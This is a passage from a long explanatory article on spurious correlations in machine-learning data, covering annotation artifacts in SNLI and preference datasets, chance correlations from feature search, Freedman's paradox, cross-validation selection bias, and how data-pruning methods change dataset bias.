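| 0.01 | 50.3% | 214,000 | 970,000 |

With these numbers, the test detects the bias only about half the time, because the observed share is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. We would need about 4,700 occurrences of a single word to detect r = 0.1 nine times in ten.

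Gardner and colleagues write that realistic datasets will deviate more and more from the competency standard as they grow. In their model, though, the expected size of each deviation stays the same as the dataset grows, and the test can detect more of the deviations.

### Testing SNLI word by word

For SNLI, the test compares each word's share with a third instead of a half. Gardner and colleagues applied it to all 28,000 vocabulary words and found many more deviations than earlier work had suggested. Gururangan and colleagues had ranked words by how much they raise the probability of a label, which favours words like "nobody", "sleeping" and "vacation". The test also accounts for how often a word occurs. The two words with the strongest evidence of a link to the neutral label were "for" and "to", which are extremely common and could come from the purpose clauses that workers liked to add.

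The test probably overstates the evidence for individual words a little, because it treats every occurrence as an independent draw. Gardner and colleagues count a word twice if it appears twice in the same example, and a worker who likes a word may use it in many sentences. Yule objected to significance tests on yearly records for the same reason.

A significant result also doesn't prove that a correlation is spurious. Gardner and colleagues ran the test on a grammar problem too, in which a program must decide whether a phrase belongs to a verb or a noun. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" belongs to "ate", and in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" belongs to "spaghetti". The combination of "have" and "of" predicted the noun almost perfectly, but they acknowledge that this isn't an artifact, because the alternative is hardly possible in English.

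*UNMASK* uses a similar test but also requires a minimum odds ratio. This prevents a very large dataset from producing a long list of trivial biases. However, it could also exclude words like "for" and "to", and Gardner and colleagues think such small biases matter because models learn them.

To show this, they gave trained models a single word, once as the premise with no hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with no premise, and averaged the two probabilities each model assigned to a label. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest.

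| Dataset | Label | Difference in the model's average probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | Entailment | 14.7 points |
| SNLI | Neutral | 7.9 points |
| SNLI | Contradiction | 12.5 points |
| RTE | Entailment | 2.2 points |

RTE is an older inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, and Gardner and colleagues think its small size explains the smaller effect. They also used a different model for RTE, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not reveal how a model treats the same word in a sentence.

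### Can editing or filtering remove the bias?

One remedy is to have people change a few words in existing examples and record the new labels. Whether this works depends mainly on how often the edits change the label. Let s be that probability, and let e be the share of a word's occurrences in the edited texts that the editors inserted. Gardner and colleagues prove a result that we can rearrange as

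excess after editing = (1 − e)(1 − 2s) × excess before editing

where the excess is the amount by which P(y = 1 | x) differs from a half. The correlation disappears if half the edits change the label. If every edit changes the label, a word that stays in place ends up with its correlation reversed. The correlation would also disappear if editors had inserted every occurrence of the word, but Gardner and colleagues dismiss this as impractical.

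They compared the formula with edits to two datasets. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, the median s across words was 0.429, which leaves about 14% of the original excess if e is zero. Almost none of the words in the edited questions deviated significantly. For IMDb, a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the spread of deviations looked the same before and after, as we would expect if each word's correlation kept its size but changed direction.

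A surplus of "yes" answers could also explain why many words in the original BoolQ questions leaned towards "yes". In a test that compares each word's share of "yes" answers with 50%, such a surplus would produce this pattern even if the wording had nothing to do with the answer.

The proof also assumes that edits to different words are independent of each other and of whether the label changes. Gardner and colleagues say human editors can't realistically achieve this. Someone who wants to make a review negative will remove "amazing" because of what it means. The researchers therefore offer the result as a guideline to change the label about half the time and keep checking the edited data.

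Adding annotators helps only if their habits differ. If one person overuses "tall" in neutral sentences and another overuses "sad", each bias is weaker in the combined data. But habits that come from shared instructions do not average out, and every SNLI worker could have read the example about the dogs.

Another option is to filter the data after it is collected. Gardner and colleagues repeated their test on SNLI examples that an earlier method had classified as "ambiguous" based on a model's predictions during training. After they balanced the labels, these examples had far fewer significant words than a random sample of the same size. The reduction included words with small deviations as well as extreme ones. They present this part of their analysis as a starting point rather than a rigorous result.

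Filtering can also create such correlations. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if we delete every contradiction containing the word "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed sentences and becomes a clue to those labels instead. In the rejection model, this filter acts as a second collector with r = 1 who rejects the opposite combination.

### When language models write the examples

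Examples written by language models also contain these correlations, and they are often stronger. Proebsting and Poliak gave three models from 2023 the instructions that the SNLI workers had received, and had each write hypotheses for the same captions. Classifiers trained on the hypotheses alone correctly labeled 86% to 96% of the model-written examples, compared with 72% of the human-written ones.

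The clues were also simpler. Using only ten words, a basic classifier was right more than 60% of the time on each model's sentences, but barely beat guessing on the human ones. GPT-4's most common contradiction was that somebody was swimming in a pool, a phrase that occurs more than 10,000 times in the GPT-4 dataset's 133,629 training pairs. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of a sample of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than for SNLI, so checking the examples one at a time would not have revealed these clues.

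Under the rejection model, a dataset from one language model resembles a dataset written entirely by one annotator, with no one else's habits to offset that annotator's own. But the comparison with human workers isn't perfectly fair to the models, because Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt, and the models wrote for each caption separately, so they couldn't follow the advice to human workers against reusing sentences.

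The problem can be worse when a benchmark's right and wrong answers come from different writers. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) audited 14 benchmarks using six features that ignore meaning, such as word count and the number of negations. They measured how well these features separate right answers from wrong ones by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one (0.5 is chance).

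| Benchmark | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| HaluEval QA | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.715 |
| SNLI | 0.591 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 |

In HaluEval QA, the invented answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. MedHallu pairs reference conclusions about medical questions with false answers written by a language model, so almost any quirk of the model's style can reveal which answer is false. In TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the main clue is negation, though Namjoo and colleagues caution that a negative answer is often the natural reply to a misconception. A low score doesn't show that a dataset is free of such clues, because the six features miss telltale words such as "sleeping". This is one reason SNLI looks better here than it did in 2018.

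Some recent datasets may have avoided these artifacts. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which concerns Southeast Asian cultures, reports that language models scored between 21% and 29% when they were given only the hypothesis, below the 33% expected from guessing. This is good evidence only if the models had a chance to learn the writers' habits from labeled hypotheses, because otherwise they would score badly even on a dataset full of artifacts.

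### When people choose between answers

In preference data, people usually choose between two responses written by language models, so the correlations depend on both the judges and the responses they see. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, searched seven such datasets for features that predict the winner. In one of them, Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, after adjustment for length. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to sustainability is an unlikely explanation. The dataset's creators had asked a model for responses with diverse values, and the model brought up sustainability in reply to unrelated questions. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even where it matters.

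The correlations also depend on who judges the responses. On LMArena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, which used paid workers, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered that chance by 14 percentage points.

Not every such correlation is a mistake. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a widely used training set. When only one of the two responses used a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The rejection model would produce the same figure if somebody discarded 47% of the pairs where the unstructured response won, but people may simply like lists. When Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to differ mainly in structure, reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges in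 about 15% of cases, compared with more than half for jargon and vagueness. These tests used about 100 English questions per feature, so small differences between features mean little.

Length is a similarly mixed case. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that annotators favour longer responses and that training amplifies this preference. It also cites a study in which two methods for reducing the correlation with length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people wanted a longer answer.

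The mix of questions can create a correlation between agreeing with the user and being preferred. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly each response agreed with the user's claims. They subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed less from the share in which it agreed more. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (the former name of LMArena) and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie, with both responses agreeing equally.

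For false or unsupportable moral claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. But agreement also won more often when the user's factual claims were correct, by 14.2 points in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset with many correct claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree with users in general.

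## Can chance, or a search through many features, do the same?

Chance alone can make an independent feature predict the label in a sample, and a search through enough features will usually find one that seems to predict it well. Searching through features differs from selecting examples. In a table with a row for each photograph and a column for each feature, a collector who rejects watermarked photographs of dogs removes rows. This changes the distribution, so the watermark does predict the label among the photographs that remain. Someone who searches through features chooses columns, which leaves the distribution unchanged, but they are likely to pick columns that happen to match the labels in this sample.

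### How large are chance correlations?

Suppose we have n examples and a feature that is independent of the label. To calculate their correlation in the sample, we rescale both to have mean 0 and variance 1, multiply them for each example, and average the n products. Each product has mean 0 and variance 1, so the variance of their average is about 1/n. The typical size of a chance correlation is therefore

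1/√n

or 0.1 for 100 examples and 0.01 for 10,000. If we pick one feature in advance, chance will rarely mislead us by much.

The risk is greater if we examine d features and take the one with the largest correlation. Multiplied by √n, each correlation roughly follows the standard normal distribution, and the probability that it lies further than t from zero falls roughly like exp(−t²/2). We therefore expect about d · exp(−t²/2) features beyond t, and this number drops to one when t = √(2 ln d). So the largest correlation among d independent features is about

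√(2 ln d / n)

For 10,000 features and 100 examples, this is √(18.4/100), or 0.43. The formula slightly overestimates the correlation because the normal distribution has thinner tails than exp(−t²/2). *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) gives a more exact limit, which puts the median at about 0.40. For a feature picked in advance, a correlation of 0.40 would be four standard deviations from zero.

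The number of examples matters much more than the number of features, which enters only through its logarithm. Going from 10,000 features to 100 million raises the 0.43 to 0.61, while going from 100 examples to 10,000 lowers it to 0.043.

Searching through combinations of features can produce stronger chance correlations than searching through single features. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* describes simulations with 60 examples and up to 6,400 independent features. With 6,400, the best combination of four features was practically indistinguishable from the unrelated variable it was chosen to match. If that variable were the activity of a gene that causes a disease, researchers could not use the data to distinguish it from a combination of four irrelevant genes.

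Fan and colleagues predicted the activity of one gene in 90 people from 47,292 other measurements of gene activity. They used the lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero. It kept 25 measurements, and predictions from a regression on those 25 had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. But the researchers estimated that the best 23 of 47,292 irrelevant measurements would typically reach 0.99. With only three measurements, the correlation was 0.70, and the best three irrelevant ones would exceed 0.69 one time in ten.

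This comparison makes 0.92 much less impressive, but it doesn't prove that the 25 measurements are irrelevant, because the benchmark is demanding. It assumes a search for the best possible subset, which the lasso does not carry out.

### Freedman's paradox

Significance tests normally allow for chance. A simulation on freerangestats.info (2024) generated 1,000 examples with 100 predictors unrelated to the outcome, and six predictors looked significant at the 5% level, close to the expected five. In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed that the tests no longer allow for chance properly if we use the same data to screen the predictors and then to test the ones that remain.

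Freedman filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers, and treated one column as the outcome and the other 50 as predictors. After a regression on all 50, he kept the predictors that were significant at the lenient level of 25%, and ran a second regression on those. He did this ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman’s paradox*, repeated the experiment 1,000 times, with these average results:

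| | All 50 predictors | After screening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variance explained (R²) | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| F statistic | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value | 0.50 | 0.011 |

The 0.50 in the first column is expected by chance. With 100 examples, 50 irrelevant predictors explain half of the variance on average, and 100 would explain all of it. The F statistic accounts for this by dividing the variance explained per predictor by the unexplained variance per residual degree of freedom. It is about 1 when the predictors are irrelevant.

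About a quarter of the predictors, or 12.5 on average, survive the screening. If we had picked that many in advance, they would explain about an eighth of the variance. But the survivors are the ones with the largest chance effects, and they explain 0.31, so the F statistic is about

(0.31 / 12.5) / (0.69 / 87.5) = 3.1

The second test does not account for the 37 or so predictors that the screening removed, so it shows strong evidence of a relationship in data that contain none.

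Screening also distorts the estimates. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, generated 40 examples with 20 irrelevant predictors and applied stepwise selection, which adds and removes predictors one at a time according to their p-values. The 95% confidence intervals for the predictors that survived contained the true value, zero, only 42% of the time instead of 95%. With a threshold of 5% instead of the software's default of 15%, the intervals would never contain zero, because a predictor would survive only if its interval excluded zero.

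Stepwise selection can also exaggerate weak but real effects. In another simulation by Lukacs and colleagues, a predictor with a true coefficient of 0.05 had an average estimate of 0.168 after stepwise selection, more than three times the true value, because the procedure kept the predictor mainly in samples that exaggerated its effect. When they averaged over all possible models, giving more weight to those with better support from the data, the average estimate was 0.031. In the simulation with 20 irrelevant predictors, this averaging also brought the coverage of the confidence intervals back to about 95%.

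### Choosing genes before cross-validation

Researchers usually judge a model by its errors on examples it was not trained on. When examples are scarce, they use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. Cross-validation fails to guard against chance correlations if they have already used all the examples to choose the features.

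*Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) identified this mistake in research on cancer diagnosis. Several groups had reported that two or three genes, out of thousands, could classify tissue samples with few or no errors. Ambroise and McLachlan reanalysed two of the datasets. One had 62 colon samples (40 tumour, 22 normal) with measurements of 2,000 genes, and the other had 72 samples from two types of leukaemia, with 7,129 genes. They compared the error rate when they chose the genes using every sample with the rate when they chose them again in each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training samples.

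| Data | Error when all samples help choose the genes | Error when genes are chosen anew in each round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colon | 6.5% | About 15% |
| Leukaemia | 0% | About 5% |
| Colon, with shuffled labels | Close to 0% | 40–45% |

The figures in the first column are for three genes in the top two rows and 128 in the last. For the last row, the researchers shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times, so that no gene could have a real connection with them. The faulty procedure still found sets of genes that seemed to classify the samples almost perfectly. The corrected error rate is close to the rate of about 46% expected from guessing "tumour" for a random 40 of the 62 samples.

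With 2,000 genes and 62 samples, the formula for the largest chance correlation gives about 0.5, so some irrelevant genes will match the labels rather well. If we choose those genes using all 62 samples and then leave one out for testing, we have already used its label to choose genes that match it. The test is therefore no longer independent of the training, even though the final classifier was not trained on that sample.

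The correction matters less for the leukaemia data because the two leukaemia types are easy to tell apart. Even the corrected figures in the top two rows may be slightly too low, because Ambroise and McLachlan first reduced each dataset to 400 genes using all the samples, to save computing time. They also noticed that the bias almost disappeared for one method when they removed colon samples with doubtful labels. They did not find this reassuring, since selecting samples as well as genes, by deleting the samples that are hard to classify, would make any classifier look good.

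*Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* describes a less severe form of the same bias. Researchers draw up several candidate sets of genes from the training samples alone, but then pick the set that does best on the validation samples. This makes the validation samples part of the training, so a fair estimate of the error requires other samples that played no part in the choice.

### What fresh data can and cannot expose

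We can detect a correlation that came from a search by measuring it again on fresh data. If we pick the feature most correlated with the label from 10,000 irrelevant ones, using 100 examples, its expected correlation falls from about 0.4 on those examples to zero on another 100, where the standard deviation is 0.1. The new examples can come from the same dataset, as long as nobody used them in the search.

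A correlation made by selecting examples passes this test. If we set aside a random third of the 600 selected photographs for testing, the rule "say dog if there is a watermark" will be right about 83% of the time in both parts, and in any new photographs the same collector gathers in the same way.

| | Correlation found by searching irrelevant features | Correlation made by selecting examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
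| As the number of examples grows | Shrinks towards zero | Stays the same |
| In held-out examples from the same dataset | Disappears | Remains |
| In new data gathered under the same selection rule | Disappears | Remains |
| In new data from the source distribution | Disappears | Disappears |

A good result on held-out data is therefore evidence against chance, but not against selection. Likewise, the significance test for single words in the previous section can rule out chance as the reason "nobody" is associated with contradictions, but it doesn't show whether the link holds outside the collection. Detecting a selection effect requires test data from a process that did not apply the same selection rule.

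### Do models learn accidental links?

Large models can learn accidental correlations without an explicit search, because training adjusts them to whatever patterns reduce the error. Many of these correlations involve rare patterns. A mark that occurs in only one training image is perfectly correlated with that image's label. If a mark occurs at random in three images, and there are ten equally common classes, the chance that all three images belong to the same class is one in a hundred.

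In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) tested how many examples a network needs to learn a spurious correlation. They used three standard datasets of small images, each with ten classes and 50,000 to 60,000 training examples. They added a fixed pattern, such as a small square in the corner or a layer of random noise, to a few training images of one class. After training, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1.

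For the strongest noise pattern, this share rose significantly when as few as one to three training images had the pattern. The result held for all three collections and both classes tested, averaged over five networks each time. Three images with the pattern out of 60,000 create only about 0.0002 bits of mutual information between the pattern and the label. Small squares were generally harder to learn than noise spread over the whole image.

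Accuracy on unmarked images from CIFAR10, a dataset of animal and vehicle photographs, stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all the networks, so ordinary test scores did not reveal the problem. When the researchers added the pattern to every test image from the other classes, accuracy began to fall further once about 10 to 100 training images had contained the pattern. Some patterns were strong enough to reduce accuracy even in networks trained without them, so the learned link does not account for all the errors on marked images.

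Yang and colleagues also tested natural backgrounds, using photographs of objects in settings such as autumn scenery or water. They removed all photographs of one setting from the training data, then put back a few that showed a single class. In five of nine trials, ten photographs were enough to make the network significantly more likely to assign other objects in that setting to the same class. Chance would produce a significant result in about one trial in twenty, so the effect is real, but it is less consistent than with artificial marks. The training data in all these experiments contained no counterexamples, such as an image from another class with the same mark, and a few of those might weaken the link considerably.

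Such links also create a privacy risk. Yang and colleagues cite an example from earlier research in which a training set included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background, and the classifier became more likely to identify anyone against a pink background as Blair. An outsider could use this to infer that the picture was in the training set.

### Why a model uses a feature it does not need

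A model can also rely on a spurious feature when the core feature would be enough. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse this mathematically. They divide each input into a core part c and a spurious part a, such as a boat and the blue background behind it. The label y depends only on the core part, plus noise, but the two parts are correlated. To measure how much a trained model f relies on the background, they replace the boat with the core part c̃ of an unrelated image and calculate

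reliance = Cov( f(c̃, a), y )

where y is still the label of the original image. If the output tends to match the original label although the boat has gone, it can only be because of the background. A model that ignores the background has a reliance of zero.

This measure would not detect a purely accidental link. If the background were independent of the boat in the distribution as a whole, the covariance would be zero even if a few odd training images had made the model respond strongly to backgrounds. The measure suits correlations that hold throughout the distribution, including those that selection creates.

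Bombari and Mondelli study ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. It minimises the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding such a penalty is called regularisation.

A small example shows how the penalty creates reliance. Suppose c and a are single numbers with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the label is c plus noise, and we have unlimited data. Solving for the coefficient of a and multiplying it by the covariance between a and y gives

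reliance = ρ²λ / ((1 + λ)² − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.8, the results are:

| Penalty λ | Coefficient of core feature | Coefficient of spurious feature | Reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Without a penalty, the regression gives the spurious feature no weight. With a penalty on the squares of the coefficients, it gives the spurious feature some weight, because dividing the weight between two correlated features incurs a smaller penalty than putting it all on one. A very large penalty makes every coefficient small, so the reliance on the spurious feature shrinks along with the rest of the output.

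A penalty is useful only when data is limited, because it can then improve predictions by damping the effects of noise. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under conditions that include having many more examples than input dimensions, the penalty that gives the lowest error on test data from the same distribution lies in a range where reliance is positive and still rising with λ. So someone who tunes the penalty by the test score will choose a model that uses the background. This is sensible as long as boats in new pictures also tend to have blue backgrounds.

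Reliance on the background causes errors on images that combine objects with unrelated backgrounds. If outputs and labels both have mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error on these images is at least 2 − 2√(1 − R²), where R is the reliance. For R = 0.5, this lower bound is about 0.27.

Bombari and Mondelli's upper limit on reliance is higher when the spurious part is strongly correlated with the core part, and when the spurious part is simple, meaning that most of its variation follows a few directions. A plain blue background is simple because its pixels mostly vary together. In an experiment with 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks, Bombari and Mondelli altered the backgrounds to spread the variation over more directions, and the models relied on the backgrounds less.

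Ordinary linear regression without a penalty therefore seems safe, provided there are more examples than coefficients. Neural networks, however, often have more parameters than training examples (over-parameterisation). Bombari and Mondelli found that a small network relied on the spurious feature even with almost no penalty. To explain this, they analyse a simplified network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the output weights. They prove that if the first layer is wide enough, the network's predictions nearly match those of ridge regression with a positive penalty, even without an added penalty.

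The size of this hidden penalty depends on how nonlinear the network's units are, and doubling the number of examples halves it. With 2,000 examples and 800 input dimensions, the penalty was about 0.05 for a common type of unit. It was about 0.005 for units that were almost linear, and the reliance nearly vanished. The proof covers only the simplified network, but a small network with both layers trained behaved similarly in experiments.

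Yang and colleagues found that regularisation had the opposite effect. Weight decay, which also penalises large weights, reduced their networks' reliance on the added patterns but did not remove it. They suggest that the penalty suppresses features that occur in only a few training examples. We can check this for a linear model with one feature, where the penalty multiplies the coefficient by v/(v + λ), with v the feature's average squared value. For a mark on three of 60,000 images, v is 0.00005, so a penalty of 0.001 reduces the coefficient to about a twentieth. For a watermark on half of the images, v is 0.5, and the same penalty hardly changes the coefficient. Regularisation can therefore weaken a link that depends on a few images, but it hardly weakens one that selection has created throughout the data.

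## What happens when an algorithm chooses the training data?

When an algorithm chooses the training data, it can strengthen, weaken or create a spurious correlation, because its selection rule often depends on a pattern and the label together. Developers use algorithms to discard examples that seem to add little, to keep only model outputs that receive a high reward, or to pick preference pairs with a specially instructed language model. Nobody has to look at the individual examples, so a change in how often a pattern occurs can easily go unnoticed.

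### How pruning methods score examples

Pruning means discarding part of a training set in the hope that a model trained on the rest will do about as well. Researchers call the part they keep a coreset. Most methods give each example a score and then apply a policy, such as keeping the highest scores. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared five scores on ten datasets with known spurious correlations.

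Three of the scores require a surrogate, a model that the researchers first train on the full dataset. The EL2N score measures the surrogate's error. If p lists the probabilities it assigns to the labels, and y has a 1 for the correct label and a 0 for every other, then

EL2N = ‖p − y‖

which is the straight-line distance between the two lists. With two labels this equals √2 times the probability given to the wrong one. An example scores 0.07 if the surrogate gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, and 1.34 if it gives it 0.05. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the surrogate's probabilities, so it is highest when they are evenly divided. The forgetting score counts how often the surrogate learns to classify an example correctly during training and later gets it wrong again.

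The other two scores use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained network uses to represent an input. SelfSup groups the embeddings into clusters and measures the distance from each example to the nearest cluster centre. SupProto measures the distance from each example to the centre of its own class. A high value on any of the five scores is supposed to indicate a difficult or unusual example.

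Dharmasiri and colleagues kept the most difficult examples, the easiest, those closest to the median score, or a mixture from 50 score bands. They compared these subsets with random ones, and with balanced random ones that had equal numbers of examples from each combination of label and spurious feature, as far as the data allowed. Only the balanced subsets require someone to know what the spurious feature is.

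### Why errors depend on both pattern and label

Suppose a surrogate gives "dog" a higher probability whenever it detects a watermark. The watermark reduces the surrogate's error on dogs and increases it on cats. Someone who keeps the easiest examples will favour watermarked dogs and unmarked cats, much like the collector of the 600 photographs. The selection rule doesn't factor into a part for the watermark and a part for the animal, so it changes the correlation between them.

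Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a result of this kind for a simplified model of neural network training. They call examples whose spurious feature agrees with the label the majority, and the others the minority. If α is the majority's share of the data, and βs and βc are the strengths of the spurious and core features, the condition is

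βs · (2α − 1) > βc

If the spurious feature is strong enough relative to the core feature, there is a period early in training when the expected loss is below log 2 for every majority example and above log 2 for every minority example. A model that gives two labels equal probability has a loss of log 2. During this period, any score that rises with the loss therefore separates the examples by their spurious feature, however easy or hard the core feature is. If 95% of examples are in the majority, the spurious feature only has to be about 11% stronger than the core feature for this to happen.

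If α is a half, the left side is zero and the condition fails. So in this model the surrogate favours the feature early on only if the feature already predicts the label. But a score based on errors can create a correlation where there was none, if the pattern makes one class harder to recognise.

In the earlier example, 400 of the 500 dogs have long muzzles, but the watermark hides 150 of those muzzles. A surrogate that relies only on long muzzles recognises 250 dogs with certainty. It can't distinguish the other 250 dogs from the 500 cats, so it gives all 750 a one-in-three probability of being a dog. The EL2N score is 0 for the recognisable dogs, 0.47 for the cats and 0.94 for the remaining dogs.

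Keeping the easiest 750 photographs leaves 50 watermarked dogs, 200 unmarked dogs, 250 watermarked cats and 250 unmarked cats. Dogs now appear in 17% of the watermarked photographs and 44% of the unmarked ones. The odds ratio has fallen from 1 to 0.25, even though the surrogate did not use the watermark to tell dogs from cats.

### Pruning ten biased datasets

To measure the correlation in a subset, Dharmasiri and colleagues define

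bias level = max P(a | y) / P(a)

where the maximum is over every label y and every value a of the spurious feature. The bias level is 1 if the two are independent. For the 600 photographs it is 0.83/0.5, or 1.67. The fraction also equals P(y | a)/P(y), so it can't exceed 1/P(y). With two equally common labels the highest possible bias level is 2, and with ten it is 10, which makes it hard to compare datasets that have different numbers of labels.

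The bias level also depends on how common each label is. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, about 95% of each kind of bird has the matching background. The full dataset has a bias level of 3.67 because waterbirds are in the minority, which makes water backgrounds rare. A random tenth of it has a bias level of only 1.87 because Dharmasiri and colleagues selected equal numbers from each class where they could. The odds ratio is about 360 in both.

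The table lists the starting bias levels and the results of training on 40% of each dataset, selected at random or by EL2N. The last three columns give worst-group accuracy (%), which is a model's accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where it does worst.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | Starting bias level | Random | Difficult | Easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
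| cMNIST | Ten digits | Colour | 10.38 | 62.0 | 87.2 | 0.0 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 3.67 | 58.2 | 74.6 | 30.2 |
| Urbancars-A | Urban or country car | Background and nearby object | 1.99 | 16.8 | 23.2 | 7.2 |
| Urbancars-B | Urban or country car | Background | 1.90 | 44.8 | 52.0 | 15.6 |
| Urbancars-C | Urban or country car | Nearby object | 1.90 | 52.0 | 54.0 | 49.6 |
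| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 1.41 | 73.8 | 78.5 | 58.6 |
| Nico-spurious | Six kinds of object | Setting | 11.06 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
| CivilComments | Toxic or neutral comment | Mention of a social group | 1.45 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 43.2 |
| MultiNLI | Inference between sentences | Negation | 2.28 | 60.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 1.62 | 58.9 | 38.3 | 79.0 |

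All ten datasets had a bias level well above 1 before pruning. So the study shows how pruning changes an existing correlation, but doesn't test whether pruning can create one between independent variables, as happens in the photograph example.

An algorithm that chooses the training data can greatly change how strongly a spurious feature correlates with the label. Urbancars-C has 8,000 pictures, of which 400 are counterexamples to the correlation, such as an urban car next to a rural object. When Dharmasiri and colleagues kept a random 10%, the bias level was 1.92. When they kept the easiest 10% by EL2N, it rose to 2.0, the maximum for two equal classes, so practically no counterexamples were left. When they kept the most difficult 10%, it fell to 1.54. If the correlation weakened equally for both kinds of car, about 23% of those 800 pictures were counterexamples. That is 184 of the original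 400, compared with about 40 in a random 10%.

On Waterbirds, training on the easiest 40% of examples gave a worst-group accuracy of 30.2%, compared with 74.6% for the hardest 40%. The average accuracies were 95.2% and 98.0%, so the average alone would show little wrong with the easy subset. The easy subset may have done worse because it left out waterbirds on land. The dataset has about 1,110 waterbirds, and a balanced 40% subset uses 959 of them, so the easy policy drops about 150 of the hardest. Only 56 waterbirds in the whole dataset are on land, so it could drop all of them.

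The embedding-based scores hardly changed the bias level. With SelfSup, the 10% subsets of Urbancars-C had levels of 1.92 to 1.93 across all the policies tested, and those of Waterbirds had levels of 1.89 to 2.00. To see why, the researchers used average precision to measure how well each score ranks the counterexamples above the other pictures. On Urbancars-C, a random ranking gets 5.0%, SupProto 5.2% and the forgetting score 13.8%.

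This is compatible with Fazla and Hashemi, who show pairs of Waterbirds pictures that have similar embeddings mainly because the backgrounds match. SelfSup ignores the labels, so a landbird on water can be as close to the centre of a cluster of water scenes as a waterbird is. The score can therefore depend on the background without depending on whether the background fits the bird.

### Why a less biased subset can produce a worse model

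Keeping difficult examples usually lowered the bias level, but it did not reliably make models more robust. Counting the datasets on which the most difficult examples by EL2N gave a higher worst-group accuracy than a random subset of the same size gives this pattern:

| Share of data kept | Higher than random | Equal | Lower than random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 10% | 6 | 0 | 4 |
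| 40% | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 60% | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Dharmasiri and colleagues recommend choosing difficult examples if the subset is large enough for average accuracy to at least match that of a random subset. The 60% results support this recommendation less strongly than the 40% results do. Some individual figures may also be noisy. For instance, on CelebA at 60%, subsets with balanced groups scored 56.7%, compared with 73.3% for random subsets.

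Accuracy could be extremely low when the subset was small. On CivilComments, a model trained on the most difficult 10% of examples had an average accuracy of only 10.0%. The task has two labels, so reversing every prediction would have given 90% accuracy. The corresponding accuracy was 42.9% on MetaShift, which also has two labels, and 19.5% on MultiNLI, which has three.

The selection likely reversed the core features too, because too little data alone can't make a model do so much worse than guessing. The highest EL2N scores belong to examples on which the surrogate was confident and wrong. If a surrogate relies on insults to recognise toxic comments, its worst errors are neutral comments that contain insults and toxic ones that don't. In a subset made up of such errors, an insult predicts the neutral label. The same reversal tends to affect every feature the surrogate used, including those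 it used correctly.

Many of the examples with the largest errors may be mislabelled, since wrong labels also get high scores. To test the role of difficulty, Dharmasiri and colleagues kept the bias level constant by choosing the same number of pictures from each combination of label and spurious feature, and varied only which pictures they took. On Waterbirds and Urbancars-C, choosing the hardest pictures from each group gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than choosing at random. They also used the same number of training steps for every subset size, so a model trained on 5% of Waterbirds processed each picture 2,000 times, which gave it ample opportunity to memorise a wrong label.

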